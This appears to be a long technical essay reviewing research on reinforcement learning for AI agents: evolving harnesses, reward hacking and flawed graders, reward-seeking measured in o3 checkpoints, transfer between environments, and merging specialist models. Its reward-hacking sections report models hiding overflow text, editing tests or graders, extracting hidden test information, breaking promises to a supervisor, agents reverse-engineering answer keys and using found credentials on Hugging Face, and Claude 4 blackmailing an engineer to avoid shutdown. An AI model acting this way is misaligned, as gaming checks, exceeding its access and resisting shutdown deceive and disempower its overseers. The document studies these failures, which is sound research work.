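A developer can improve the harness along with the model. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, tried this with a method called HarnessAdapt-RL, starting from Qwen3.5-9B and mini-SWE-agent. At intervals during RL, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read recent rollouts, looked for recurring problems and proposed new tools or hooks (pieces of code that give the agent feedback as it works). The method kept a proposal only if it raised either the success rate or the share of rollouts usable for training, without lowering the other.

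Early changes gave the agent better tools for reading and editing files. Later in training, the model ran fewer tests on its own work, even though it had a testing tool and received reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by changing the tool that prepares a patch so that it runs the related tests automatically. A hook then reports any failures.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised the score by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 12.6 on a multilingual version and 6.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Part of this came from hints that another model wrote for the training tasks, which Tang and colleagues removed before testing. To separate the weights from the harness, they took two models that had trained with hints, one in the original harness and one in the changing harness, and tested each in both. These are averages over the three benchmarks:

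| | Tested in the original harness | Tested in the final harness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the original harness | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained in the changing harness | 39.1% | 44.9% |

The full method scored 9.6 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO, which averaged 35.3%. Hints account for 3.0 of those points. Another 3.2 come from giving the final tools to the model trained in the original harness, with no further training. The new weights add only 0.9 when tested in the original harness. The remaining 2.5 appear only when the model uses the tools it trained with. Taking those tools away from the trained model lowered its score by as much as 7.7 points, with the largest drop on the multilingual benchmark.

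The automatic tests suggest one way this can happen. When a tool runs the tests, training does less to teach the model to run them itself, so they don't get run in a harness without that tool. However, Tang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

Changing the harness during training was also unnecessary once a good one existed. A new model that trained with the finished harness from the start averaged 44.7%, almost the same as the full method. Searching for tools before training, with the model held fixed, produced a less useful set, and the model that trained with it averaged 41.7%.

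### Part of the environment, or a different kind of training example?

A defender of the view that only the environment changes can absorb most of this. From the policy's side, a harness that builds prompts is no stranger than a terminal that prints output. The policy gradient keeps its form, with the recorded prompts in place of the growing history:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_i | p_i) ]

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. A trainer could process every call separately, give all the calls in a rollout the same advantage, add up their terms and divide by the number of rollouts. Retokenization would then make training slower but not less correct. On this reading, the problems He and colleagues describe come from software written on the assumption that one rollout would always make one sample.

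When applying the formula, text that the harness gets from the model being trained, such as a summary or a subagent's report, counts among the model's actions rather than as part of the environment, as with a simulated user. Tang and colleagues' method changes the harness in response to the policy but keeps it fixed while collecting the rollouts for an update, so the derivation still holds for each update.

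He and colleagues make a stronger case about practice. A single response to a math problem involves one prompt, one sample and one reward, so nobody has to decide which of them to count. In a deployed harness, the numbers of prompts, samples and rewards differ, and in their experiment the best way of counting scored five points higher than the worst. This doesn't call for a new objective, but a developer who connects a production harness to a trainer written for single responses may optimize a different weighting of the rollouts without noticing.

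The harness also affects what the model learns in training. *Learning What vs. Learning How* distinguishes learning a task from learning to operate an interface, and most of Polar's gain in Codex appears to come from learning to operate the interface.

*Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) also applies that distinction to training on several harnesses. The distinction matters less to a company that sells its model and harness together, since it can accept a model that works best in its own software. Developers who release open weights need a model that works well in other harnesses too, because users choose their own. Lambert says this is why developers now train open models on several harnesses.

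## Rewards that agents can satisfy without doing the task

In any training harness, a grader assigns a reward to each rollout. For a math problem, the grader simply extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with a stored one. Nothing in the response can change the stored answer or the program that compares them.

An agent usually leaves behind a changed file, database or document, so its grader has to inspect the result. For the leap-year repair, it runs tests on the edited repository. For a customer-service task, it might compare the final order database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The reward is

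R = g(s_T)

where s_T is the state of the environment at the end of the rollout and g is the grading program. Many sequences of actions lead to states that g accepts, and some of them skip the task. Suppose the right response to a customer is to refuse a refund. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing passes. If the test files sit in the repository, the agent may be able to edit them, and if the grader runs on the same machine, the agent may be able to alter g itself.

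*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without accomplishing what the reward was meant to measure. The policy gradient does not discourage it, because a rollout that exploits a flaw in the grader counts as much as one that does the task. GRPO reinforces such exploits more strongly on hard tasks. If 31 of 32 attempts fail and the last passes by exploiting a flaw, every token the model wrote in that attempt gets an advantage of about +5.6. If half the attempts had passed honestly, the exploit's advantage would have been about +1.

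### Flawed graders for slides and terminal tasks

When the Chinese lab Zhipu AI trained its GLM-5 model to make slides, it based part of the reward on measurements of the rendered slides. The model found ways to score well on these measurements without producing good slides. For example, a slide whose text does not fit can pass an overflow check if the excess text is hidden. The developers fixed the renderer so that such slides no longer passed.

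TMax's terminal tasks use several kinds of grader. Some require a result to reach a threshold, such as 95% accuracy. Some compare the output of the agent's program with that of a reference program on many random inputs, and others check that a filter accepts clean files and rejects malicious ones. An agent that finds the correct labels can reach an accuracy threshold without building anything useful, but memorizing outputs helps little when the program is tested on many random inputs.

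The audit that found most of these graders too weak also checked for leaked answers and for instructions that did not match the test. Ivison and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Sol each faulty environment and the fault it had identified, and had it write a repaired version. The audit shows how often an agent could have passed without a correct solution, but not how often one did.

The TMax team did not have a strong model solve every task before training, which is a common but expensive precaution. Instead, they discarded groups in which all rollouts earned the same reward. This removes impossible tasks but keeps tasks that a few rollouts pass by cheating, because the rewards in those groups differ.

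Other repairs depend on where the flaw is. If a repository's history contains the future fix for a bug, a developer can delete the later history. If the agent can edit the tests, the grader can run its own copy of them on a separate machine. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader before training, which means feeding it many varied outputs to find wrong ones it accepts. The paper describes flaws such as treating printed text as evidence that a program works.

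Watching the reward during training will not reveal these flaws. If a model's share of correct solutions falls from 60% to 50% while its share of wrong solutions that pass rises from 5% to 30%, the average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.80. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting such errors, so a developer needs information from outside it. The paper proposes auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to correct the updates, which reduced hacking in simple one-step problems.

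### Lin's argument about tools

In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin writes that reward hacking becomes "much more dangerous" once a model has meaningful access to tools. His argument can be laid out as follows:

1. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including shortcuts that invalidate the task.
2. Tools open shortcuts that a model without them lacks. A model with search may look up the answer, and a coding agent may use future information in a repository or misuse logs.
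3. Better tools make a model more useful and also enlarge what he calls the attack surface, because the same access serves both purposes.
4. A hidden leak can make a policy look superhuman while it is learning to cheat, so the developer may not notice.

He concludes that the next bottlenecks in research will include the design of environments, robust evaluators and protocols against cheating.

The claim about what training reinforces follows from the formula and holds for every kind of RL. The claim that tools open shortcuts is also well supported, since TMax's audit found leaked answers in about one task in nine. The claim about better tools is less certain. A developer can block a search tool from pages that contain the answers, though finding all of them is hard. A better tool also helps the model do the task honestly, which could reduce the advantage of cheating. Whether an added tool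 produces more hacking therefore depends on how much it helps with cheating and how much it helps with honest work. Hidden leaks can also lead a developer to misread a rising score in single-response training.

### Reward hacking without tools

This problem can arise without tools. RLHF had it from the start, which is why InstructGPT's recipe included a KL penalty. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* describes a recent case that was harmless enough to become a joke. Users of GPT-5.5 noticed that it kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality option, in which it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses had already risen by 175% by the time OpenAI investigated GPT-5.1.

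Checkers for single responses have flaws too, which weakens the argument a defender of Lin could make that exact checkers had solved the problem for reasoning models and agents brought it back. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists language-model judges that accept meaningless symbols, test suites that accept programs written only for the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a right answer reached by invalid reasoning. It also describes a disagreement over whether RLVR is robust to such errors, with any hacking coming from the base model, or whether it amplifies hacking.

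The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. If a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, a correct response earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favors correct responses. If the checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong response, and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, that response earns 1 while honest attempts average 0.3. The policy can learn to exploit a consistent error because doing so is rewarded every time.

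In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) directly tested a checker that makes a consistent error. Their tasks describe eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a short logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The model answers once, with no tools. The weak checker tests only whether the rule labels each train in the problem correctly, so a response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a list of names fails while a real rule still passes.

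In one experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps under identical conditions, except that a weak checker rewarded one and a strict checker rewarded the other. For the copy trained with the weak checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's score then kept climbing while the strict checker's leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good causal evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach reward hacking to a model that takes only one action.

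They also counted the shortcuts that existing models took on 1,000 of these tasks:

| Model | Accuracy on the hardest quarter | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |

Models without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues call the shortcuts specific to models trained with RLVR. The results in the table fit that description, but RLVR does not always produce them. Olmo 3 32B took none, while Olmo 3.1, which had a longer period of RLVR, took 13. The paper presumes the training method for OpenAI's models. The shortcuts were concentrated on harder tasks, as expected if successes on those tasks are rare. The tests covered only one family of logic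 puzzles, so the rates are weak evidence about other work.

### New cause or larger opportunity?

Models learn to earn reward without doing the task in the same way with or without tools. A grader accepts something it should reject, a rollout happens to produce it, and the update makes it more likely. Models could interfere with their own grading even before they were trained as agents. In single-response RLVR on code, the grader runs the program the model wrote, and that program may be able to affect the tests. The important distinction is whether the checker executes the answer or only reads it, and it executes the output of both agents and ordinary coding models.

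Agents can search for flaws in the reward during a rollout. An agent can look for the tests, read them and adapt its work within a single attempt, whereas a model that writes one response has to find an exploit by chance, which many updates then strengthen. An agent may therefore exploit a flaw that random sampling would almost never find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during an RL run without safety training, opened grading scripts or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of samples on some tests. The paper also cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

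The ways a model can exploit a grader depend on the type of grader. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, distinguishes automated graders, which a model can hack, from graders that apply a written rubric, which it can only flatter or game. The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the worst environments it could find (Qi and colleagues, August 2026). That model cheated in dozens of cases, but it behaved about as well as the ordinary model on tasks that showed no sign of being graded.

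A false answer about trains affects only one score, but the consequences can be much larger when an agent seeking a high score acts on systems that other people use. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes an incident in June and July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations coordinated and reverse-engineered the system that generated their answer keys. One agent then found working credentials for Hugging Face, and by the next afternoon another was running code on Hugging Face's servers. The article blames RLVR for reinforcing every route to a right answer, including cheating. That is plausible, but an incident during an evaluation cannot show which part of training was responsible.

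So Lin is right about the danger, if danger includes how many opportunities agents have to satisfy a reward without doing the task and how much damage each can do. But the evidence does not support treating this as a new kind of failure.

### Models that side with their grader

A model could learn separate tricks for particular graders, or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this habit reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

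Their method changes what a model believes about its grader. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe the grader as preferring one style of code (double quotes, for example) and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, as preferring the opposite. One copy of the model trains on these documents and a second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

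Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

where R is the rate at which the model's code has feature f, and logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing.

In a check on models trained to please a known authority, the method mostly identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

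They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of the run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, Δ rose from early to late training when the grader was either of the two authorities, and changed comparatively little otherwise. The rise was pronounced on single-turn Python tasks and on an agent task, but smaller and mixed on two other evaluations, one of them ordinary agentic coding. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if tool use were driving the habit.

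The most striking result comes from a task where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. These are the rates of broken promises:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any documents, so it did not learn to break promises from them. It mostly stopped breaking promises when it believed the grader cared about honesty, even though its developer supposedly did not. The early model was much less sensitive to that belief.

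Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 gave 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the unmodified one, so the effect varies a great deal between models.

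In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the rise in reward-seeking by comparing published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This agrees with Helff and colleagues' count of zero shortcuts for Olmo 3, but Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to explain the contrast in their results. So far, the rise has been measured well, but only in one company's training run.

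### Why varied training could favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if the grader never looks at it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 if a rollout shows the trait and 0 if not, z̄ is the share of rollouts that show it, w is how strongly training favors a rollout, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if favored rollouts tend to have the trait. Suppose 20% of an agent's rollouts include some reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The covariance is 0.016 and the average reward 0.52. If each kind of rollout became more common in proportion to its reward, the share with such reasoning would rise by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 points,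 in one round. This form assumes that nothing else changes the trait. In a language model, all behaviors share the same weights, so reinforcing one rollout also changes others. The paper confirmed the pattern in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, where a trait that was absent from the reward function rose or fell with its correlation to reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

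Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking, which works everywhere, over habits that work in only one environment. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than each such habit, and that each of 100 updates multiplies the weight of the strategies it reinforces by 1.1. With one environment, both strategies grow equally and reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. With ten environments and the updates split evenly among them, each habit is reinforced only 10 times while reward-seeking is reinforced all 100 times, so reward-seeking ends up about five times as common as each habit.

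*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. The variety required roughly follows a power law in the initial frequency of reward-seeking.

By the same reasoning, varied training favors every general skill, including reading instructions carefully and testing one's own work, so it does not select for reward-seeking in particular. My made-up numbers also assume perfect transfer between environments, which real models do not have. Still, the prediction is a problem for developers of agents, because they have a reason to vary training. Bai and colleagues found that training a model in 18 harnesses instead of one helped it in harnesses it had never used. The same variety could also help reward-seeking carry over.

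### Comparing how often models cheat

An evaluator can also count how often a model cheats. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. But comparing these rates across models does not isolate the effect of RL, because the models can also differ in size, pretraining and safety training. A stronger model may also cheat less because it can finish more tasks honestly. A low rate does not rule out reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues found a model that recognized a conflict between grader and users as a test, and sided with the users because it expected the graders to reward that. To learn what training contributes, a developer would have to run the same scenarios on versions of one model saved before and after RL, or on two copies of a model, one trained with flawed graders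 and the other with repaired graders.

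## Whether abilities carry over between tasks and settings

Learning to work out what a grader rewards would be useful in any environment that has a grader. Much of what an agent learns is narrower, such as which commands one simulator accepts. The same learning algorithm can work in every environment even if each environment needs its own data. People who see agent training as the familiar problem with a new environment might expect skills learned in one environment to help in the next, but a shared algorithm does not imply this.

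The policy gradient shows why. Let J_A be the average reward in environment A and J_B the average reward in environment B. A small update of size η that uses only rollouts from A changes the reward in B by about

η × ( ∇J_A · ∇J_B )

where the dot product is positive if the two environments call for similar changes to the weights, near zero if they call for unrelated changes, and negative if what helps in A hurts in B. Nothing in the derivation fixes its sign. An agent that learns from the leap-year task to run the tests before finishing will do better in many other repositories. An agent that learns to skip reading the file, because every training task involves the same one, will do worse.

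Developers hope for three kinds of transfer. A model trained to reason within a single response might use that reasoning as an agent. An agent trained on one kind of work, such as shopping, might improve at another, such as household chores. An agent might also handle tools it never used in training. A model can show one kind of transfer without the others. For example, the small Qwen model trained through Polar could already repair code, but rarely did so in Codex until it was trained there.

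### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. They used the WebShop store, the Sokoban puzzle, the ALFWorld household and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble ALFWorld's but are harder. Because the original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates after 150 steps of RL, averaged over the last four checkpoints of three runs:

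| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Scores in the training environment rose by 36 points on average, and all twelve scores in the other environments fell, by about 4 points on average. Similar subject matter did not help. Training on ALFWorld, which has the most in common with SciWorld, lowered the SciWorld score more than training on shopping or box-pushing did.

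Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment preserves other abilities better if its observations contain more text to sort through and its tasks need longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, as they acknowledge, so they directly tested the claim about observations. They added irrelevant text to half of the training rollouts, for example by telling the household agent that a monitor was showing a shopping page. For the model trained on WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, which is higher than its score before RL, and lowered the WebShop score by one point. For the models trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban, scores in other environments improved by only about a point on average.

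The fine-tuning before RL reduced later losses in the environments it covered but increased them in Sokoban, which its data didn't include. RL on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the fine-tuned model. RL on WebShop lowered the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the score of the model without fine-tuning barely changed.

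Written reasoning seemed to matter most for transfer. A model trained on ALFWorld without reasoning before each action scored 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% for the model that reasoned. However, the model trained without reasoning was also tested without it, so some of the gap may come from the test conditions rather than from training.

A second study found small gains where the first found losses. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a search-engine quiz called SearchQA, an item-crafting game called TextCraft and a grid world called BabyAI. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others, while the smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer between tasks within one environment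 was much stronger. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

The 3.4-point average combines large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the store's search bar, whereas the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list.

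The starting models may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Liu and colleagues started from a model already trained in most of the environments they tested, so it had specialized skills to lose, while Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models without that training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the scores of Liu and colleagues' model also fell on Sokoban, which it had not been trained on. The studies also used different model families.

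Training on another environment did not usually erase what the Qwen models had learned. After training on WebShop and then on TextCraft, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score stayed at 86%. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. A developer who knows which environments matter can therefore train on all of them, so the losses are a bigger problem for tasks the developer did not anticipate.

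### From office tasks to software engineering

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report the most encouraging transfer between kinds of work. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 363 tasks from 27 categories of professional work. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and web browsing, but no software engineering, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. They first trained the model on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used RL on the same tasks.

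| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks of the same kind | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of 731 problems. If the two scores were independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of problems. The gain on Terminal-Bench is only two or three tasks.

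To find out what had carried over, Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same task before and after training. In a course-scheduling task, the original model noted that only second-year courses were allowed, then chose a first-year course while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, the original model correctly preserved certain characters, then removed them to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model kept track of the original requirement in both tasks. Surge AI, the training-data company where the research took place, concludes in its own account that new domain knowledge played little role in the improvement.

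These examples come from pairs in which only the trained model succeeded, so its behavior was bound to look better. Counts over all 731 software problems are stronger evidence. The share of attempts that ran a standard test suite rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. The reward had no term for software tests, but it gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using several tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may be greater persistence.

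The experiment cannshow that RL produced the transfer, because Mehta and colleagues did not test the model between the imitation and RL stages. A model that imitates a stronger one on spreadsheets may pick up habits, such as checking its work, that also help with code. Mehta and colleagues also ran the whole process only once. Training on the same 363 tasks a second and third time made results worse, which they interpreted as overfitting.

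It is also unclear why this model avoided the losses seen in the January study. The reason could be that it was fifteen times larger, that it was trained on 27 categories of work instead of one, or that Mehta and colleagues used LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights. They chose LoRA partly because earlier work had found that it causes less forgetting.

### Unfamiliar tools

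An agent can in principle use a tool it never encountered in training, because the prompt describes each available tool. For this to work, its skill at reading descriptions and reacting to unexpected outputs has to transfer to the new tool.

Results so far suggest that this skill transfers only in part. Mehta and colleagues' largest gain on an outside benchmark, 9.6 points, came on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with their training tasks. Gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 2.8 to 5.8 points. Toolathlon also resembles the training tasks in other ways, so the shared tools may account for only some of the difference.

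Transfer depends on an environment's replies as well as its tools. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives an agent new to it no hint of what went wrong. Xi and colleagues think this is one reason that training in other environments helped so little in ALFWorld. SearchQA is similarly strict, and an agent trained on ALFWorld kept sending it nearly identical queries.

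### Why mixing environments has a cost

If an agent loses abilities it does not practice, a developer can train them all together. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's paper on an earlier model in the same family as Nemotron 3 Ultra, reports that training on 21 environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) likewise describes one RL run in which scores on agent and reasoning tasks rose together.

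But each added environment leaves less of every batch for the others. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes updates on 8,192 rollouts, with 16 per task, which makes 512 tasks. If 16 kinds of work shared them equally, each would get 32 tasks per update. Its gradient estimate would then be four times as noisy as one from a whole batch, since noise falls with the square root of the sample size, and it would determine only a sixteenth of the combined update. This does little harm when the gradients agree, because every environment changes the weights in the same direction. When they are unrelated, each ability improves slowly, and when they conflict, an update can make some abilities worse.

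When mixed training gives each task a smaller share of the data, a developer can compensate with larger batches or longer training. Conflict between tasks, where improving one ability weakens another, is harder to fix this way. Lambert writes in his summary of Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that mixing math, code and agent work in one run eventually leads to such tradeoffs.

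### Merging specialists

Nvidia's answer was to train more than ten specialists, called teachers, and merge their abilities into one model, the student. The student first went through mixed RL. It then attempted tasks of every kind, and the teacher for each kind read the student's attempt and computed the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of a token is

A = log P_teacher − log P_student

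If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.1. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. When they agree, the advantage is zero. Nvidia calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It uses the same kind of clipped update as ordinary RL, but each token gets its own signal instead of sharing one final reward with the whole rollout.

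Nvidia did this twice, training some new teachers from the merged model in between. The last column of the table gives the share of the teacher's lead over the student that distillation recovered:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After mixed RL | After distillation | Teacher | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
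| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

On Terminal-Bench, the merged model outscored its teacher, especially on data-science tasks. Nvidia suggests the model learned something useful from office work, which would be another case of transfer between kinds of work.

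The table shows that merging worked, but it is a poor test of whether mixing had limited the student's performance. Several teachers had extra training data, some of it written by stronger models, and nobody trained a mixed run with the same data and computing power for comparison.

Merging also depended on the student working in a similar way to its teachers, because a teacher's probabilities are of little use when the student's attempt is unlike any the teacher would make. Nvidia therefore fine-tuned the student briefly on data like the teachers' before distillation. Without this step, the student scored 35.3 instead of 46.7 on GDPval and 33.0 instead of 44.4 on BrowseComp. The step made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Nvidia's explanation is that the student rarely produced the lines of reasoning used by the teacher for this task, so there was little to reinforce.

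A later Nvidia report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), found that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. To limit unwanted changes, its recipe used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for some tasks that no specialist covered.

Other labs have managed without this method. According to Interconnects, GLM-5 was trained with RL in separate stages for reasoning, agent work and general abilities, and Kimi K2.5 was trained on several kinds of work jointly. Specialist models also suit large organizations, because separate teams can build them in parallel. Their popularity is therefore only weak evidence that the abilities conflict.

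### From reasoning to agent work

In the blog post *Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents*, Yibo Zhao argues against assuming that post-training methods that work for reasoning will also work for agents. He objects that researchers test most new methods almost entirely on math and reasoning problems, and he expects many of them to do worse on long agent tasks. His example is on-policy distillation, where small differences between the teacher and the student can accumulate over a long rollout. The paper *TCOD* found that this method struggles in long-horizon training. Zhao says he has not run enough experiments to fully validate his view.

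His complaint about the evidence is fair, and it also applies to most of the research on stale data. But a method that has not been tested on agents may still work on them, and abilities can transfer even when a method does not.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Kimi-Dev* that abilities learned in a fixed workflow carry over to work as an agent. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software in a fixed sequence of single responses. One prompt asks which files contain the bug, and another supplies those files and asks for the edit. RL trained only the editing step, with a reward of 1 if the patch passed the tests. After they fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 recordings of agents at work, it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent, with one attempt per problem.

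In the fixed sequence, the model solved 60.4% of the problems, but only with 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests for each. With one of each, it solved 48.0%, almost the same as its score as an agent. Yang and colleagues argue that skills such as finding the faulty file, editing code and checking the result had prepared the model for agent work.

However, the model's preparation went beyond single-response training. Before RL, it trained on about 150 billion tokens of software data, of which about 80 billion reportedly came from repeated passes over synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents interacting with tools. It also needed the agent recordings after RL. The result therefore supports single-response training as a foundation for agents but does not show that such training is enough.

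Nvidia's results partly contradict Zhao's prediction about distillation. Distillation recovered at least 67% of the teacher's lead on all five agent benchmarks in the table, but much less on competitive programming and Humanity's Last Exam. Testing the method only on reasoning would have understated how well it worked for agents. But the results without the preparatory fine-tuning support Zhao's worry about teachers and students that differ too much.

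They also don't settle his main concern. For most agent tasks, Nvidia had the student write only one turn at a time during distillation, much as PivotRL does, because full rollouts varied so much in duration that training became inefficient. So differences between student and teacher could not build up over a long attempt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists distillation on complete agent rollouts as an open problem.

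## Whether safety training from chat carries over to agents

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests and to be honest with users. An agent built from the same model needs the same restraint in different situations. In a chat, the harm is usually visible in the request, but an agent may get a harmless request and discover halfway through the work that the quickest way to finish would hurt somebody. As with abilities, nothing in the policy gradient guarantees that conduct learned in one setting will carry over to the other.

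### Why Claude 4 misbehaved in simulated dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional scenarios that gave an agent a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause and considered three hypotheses:

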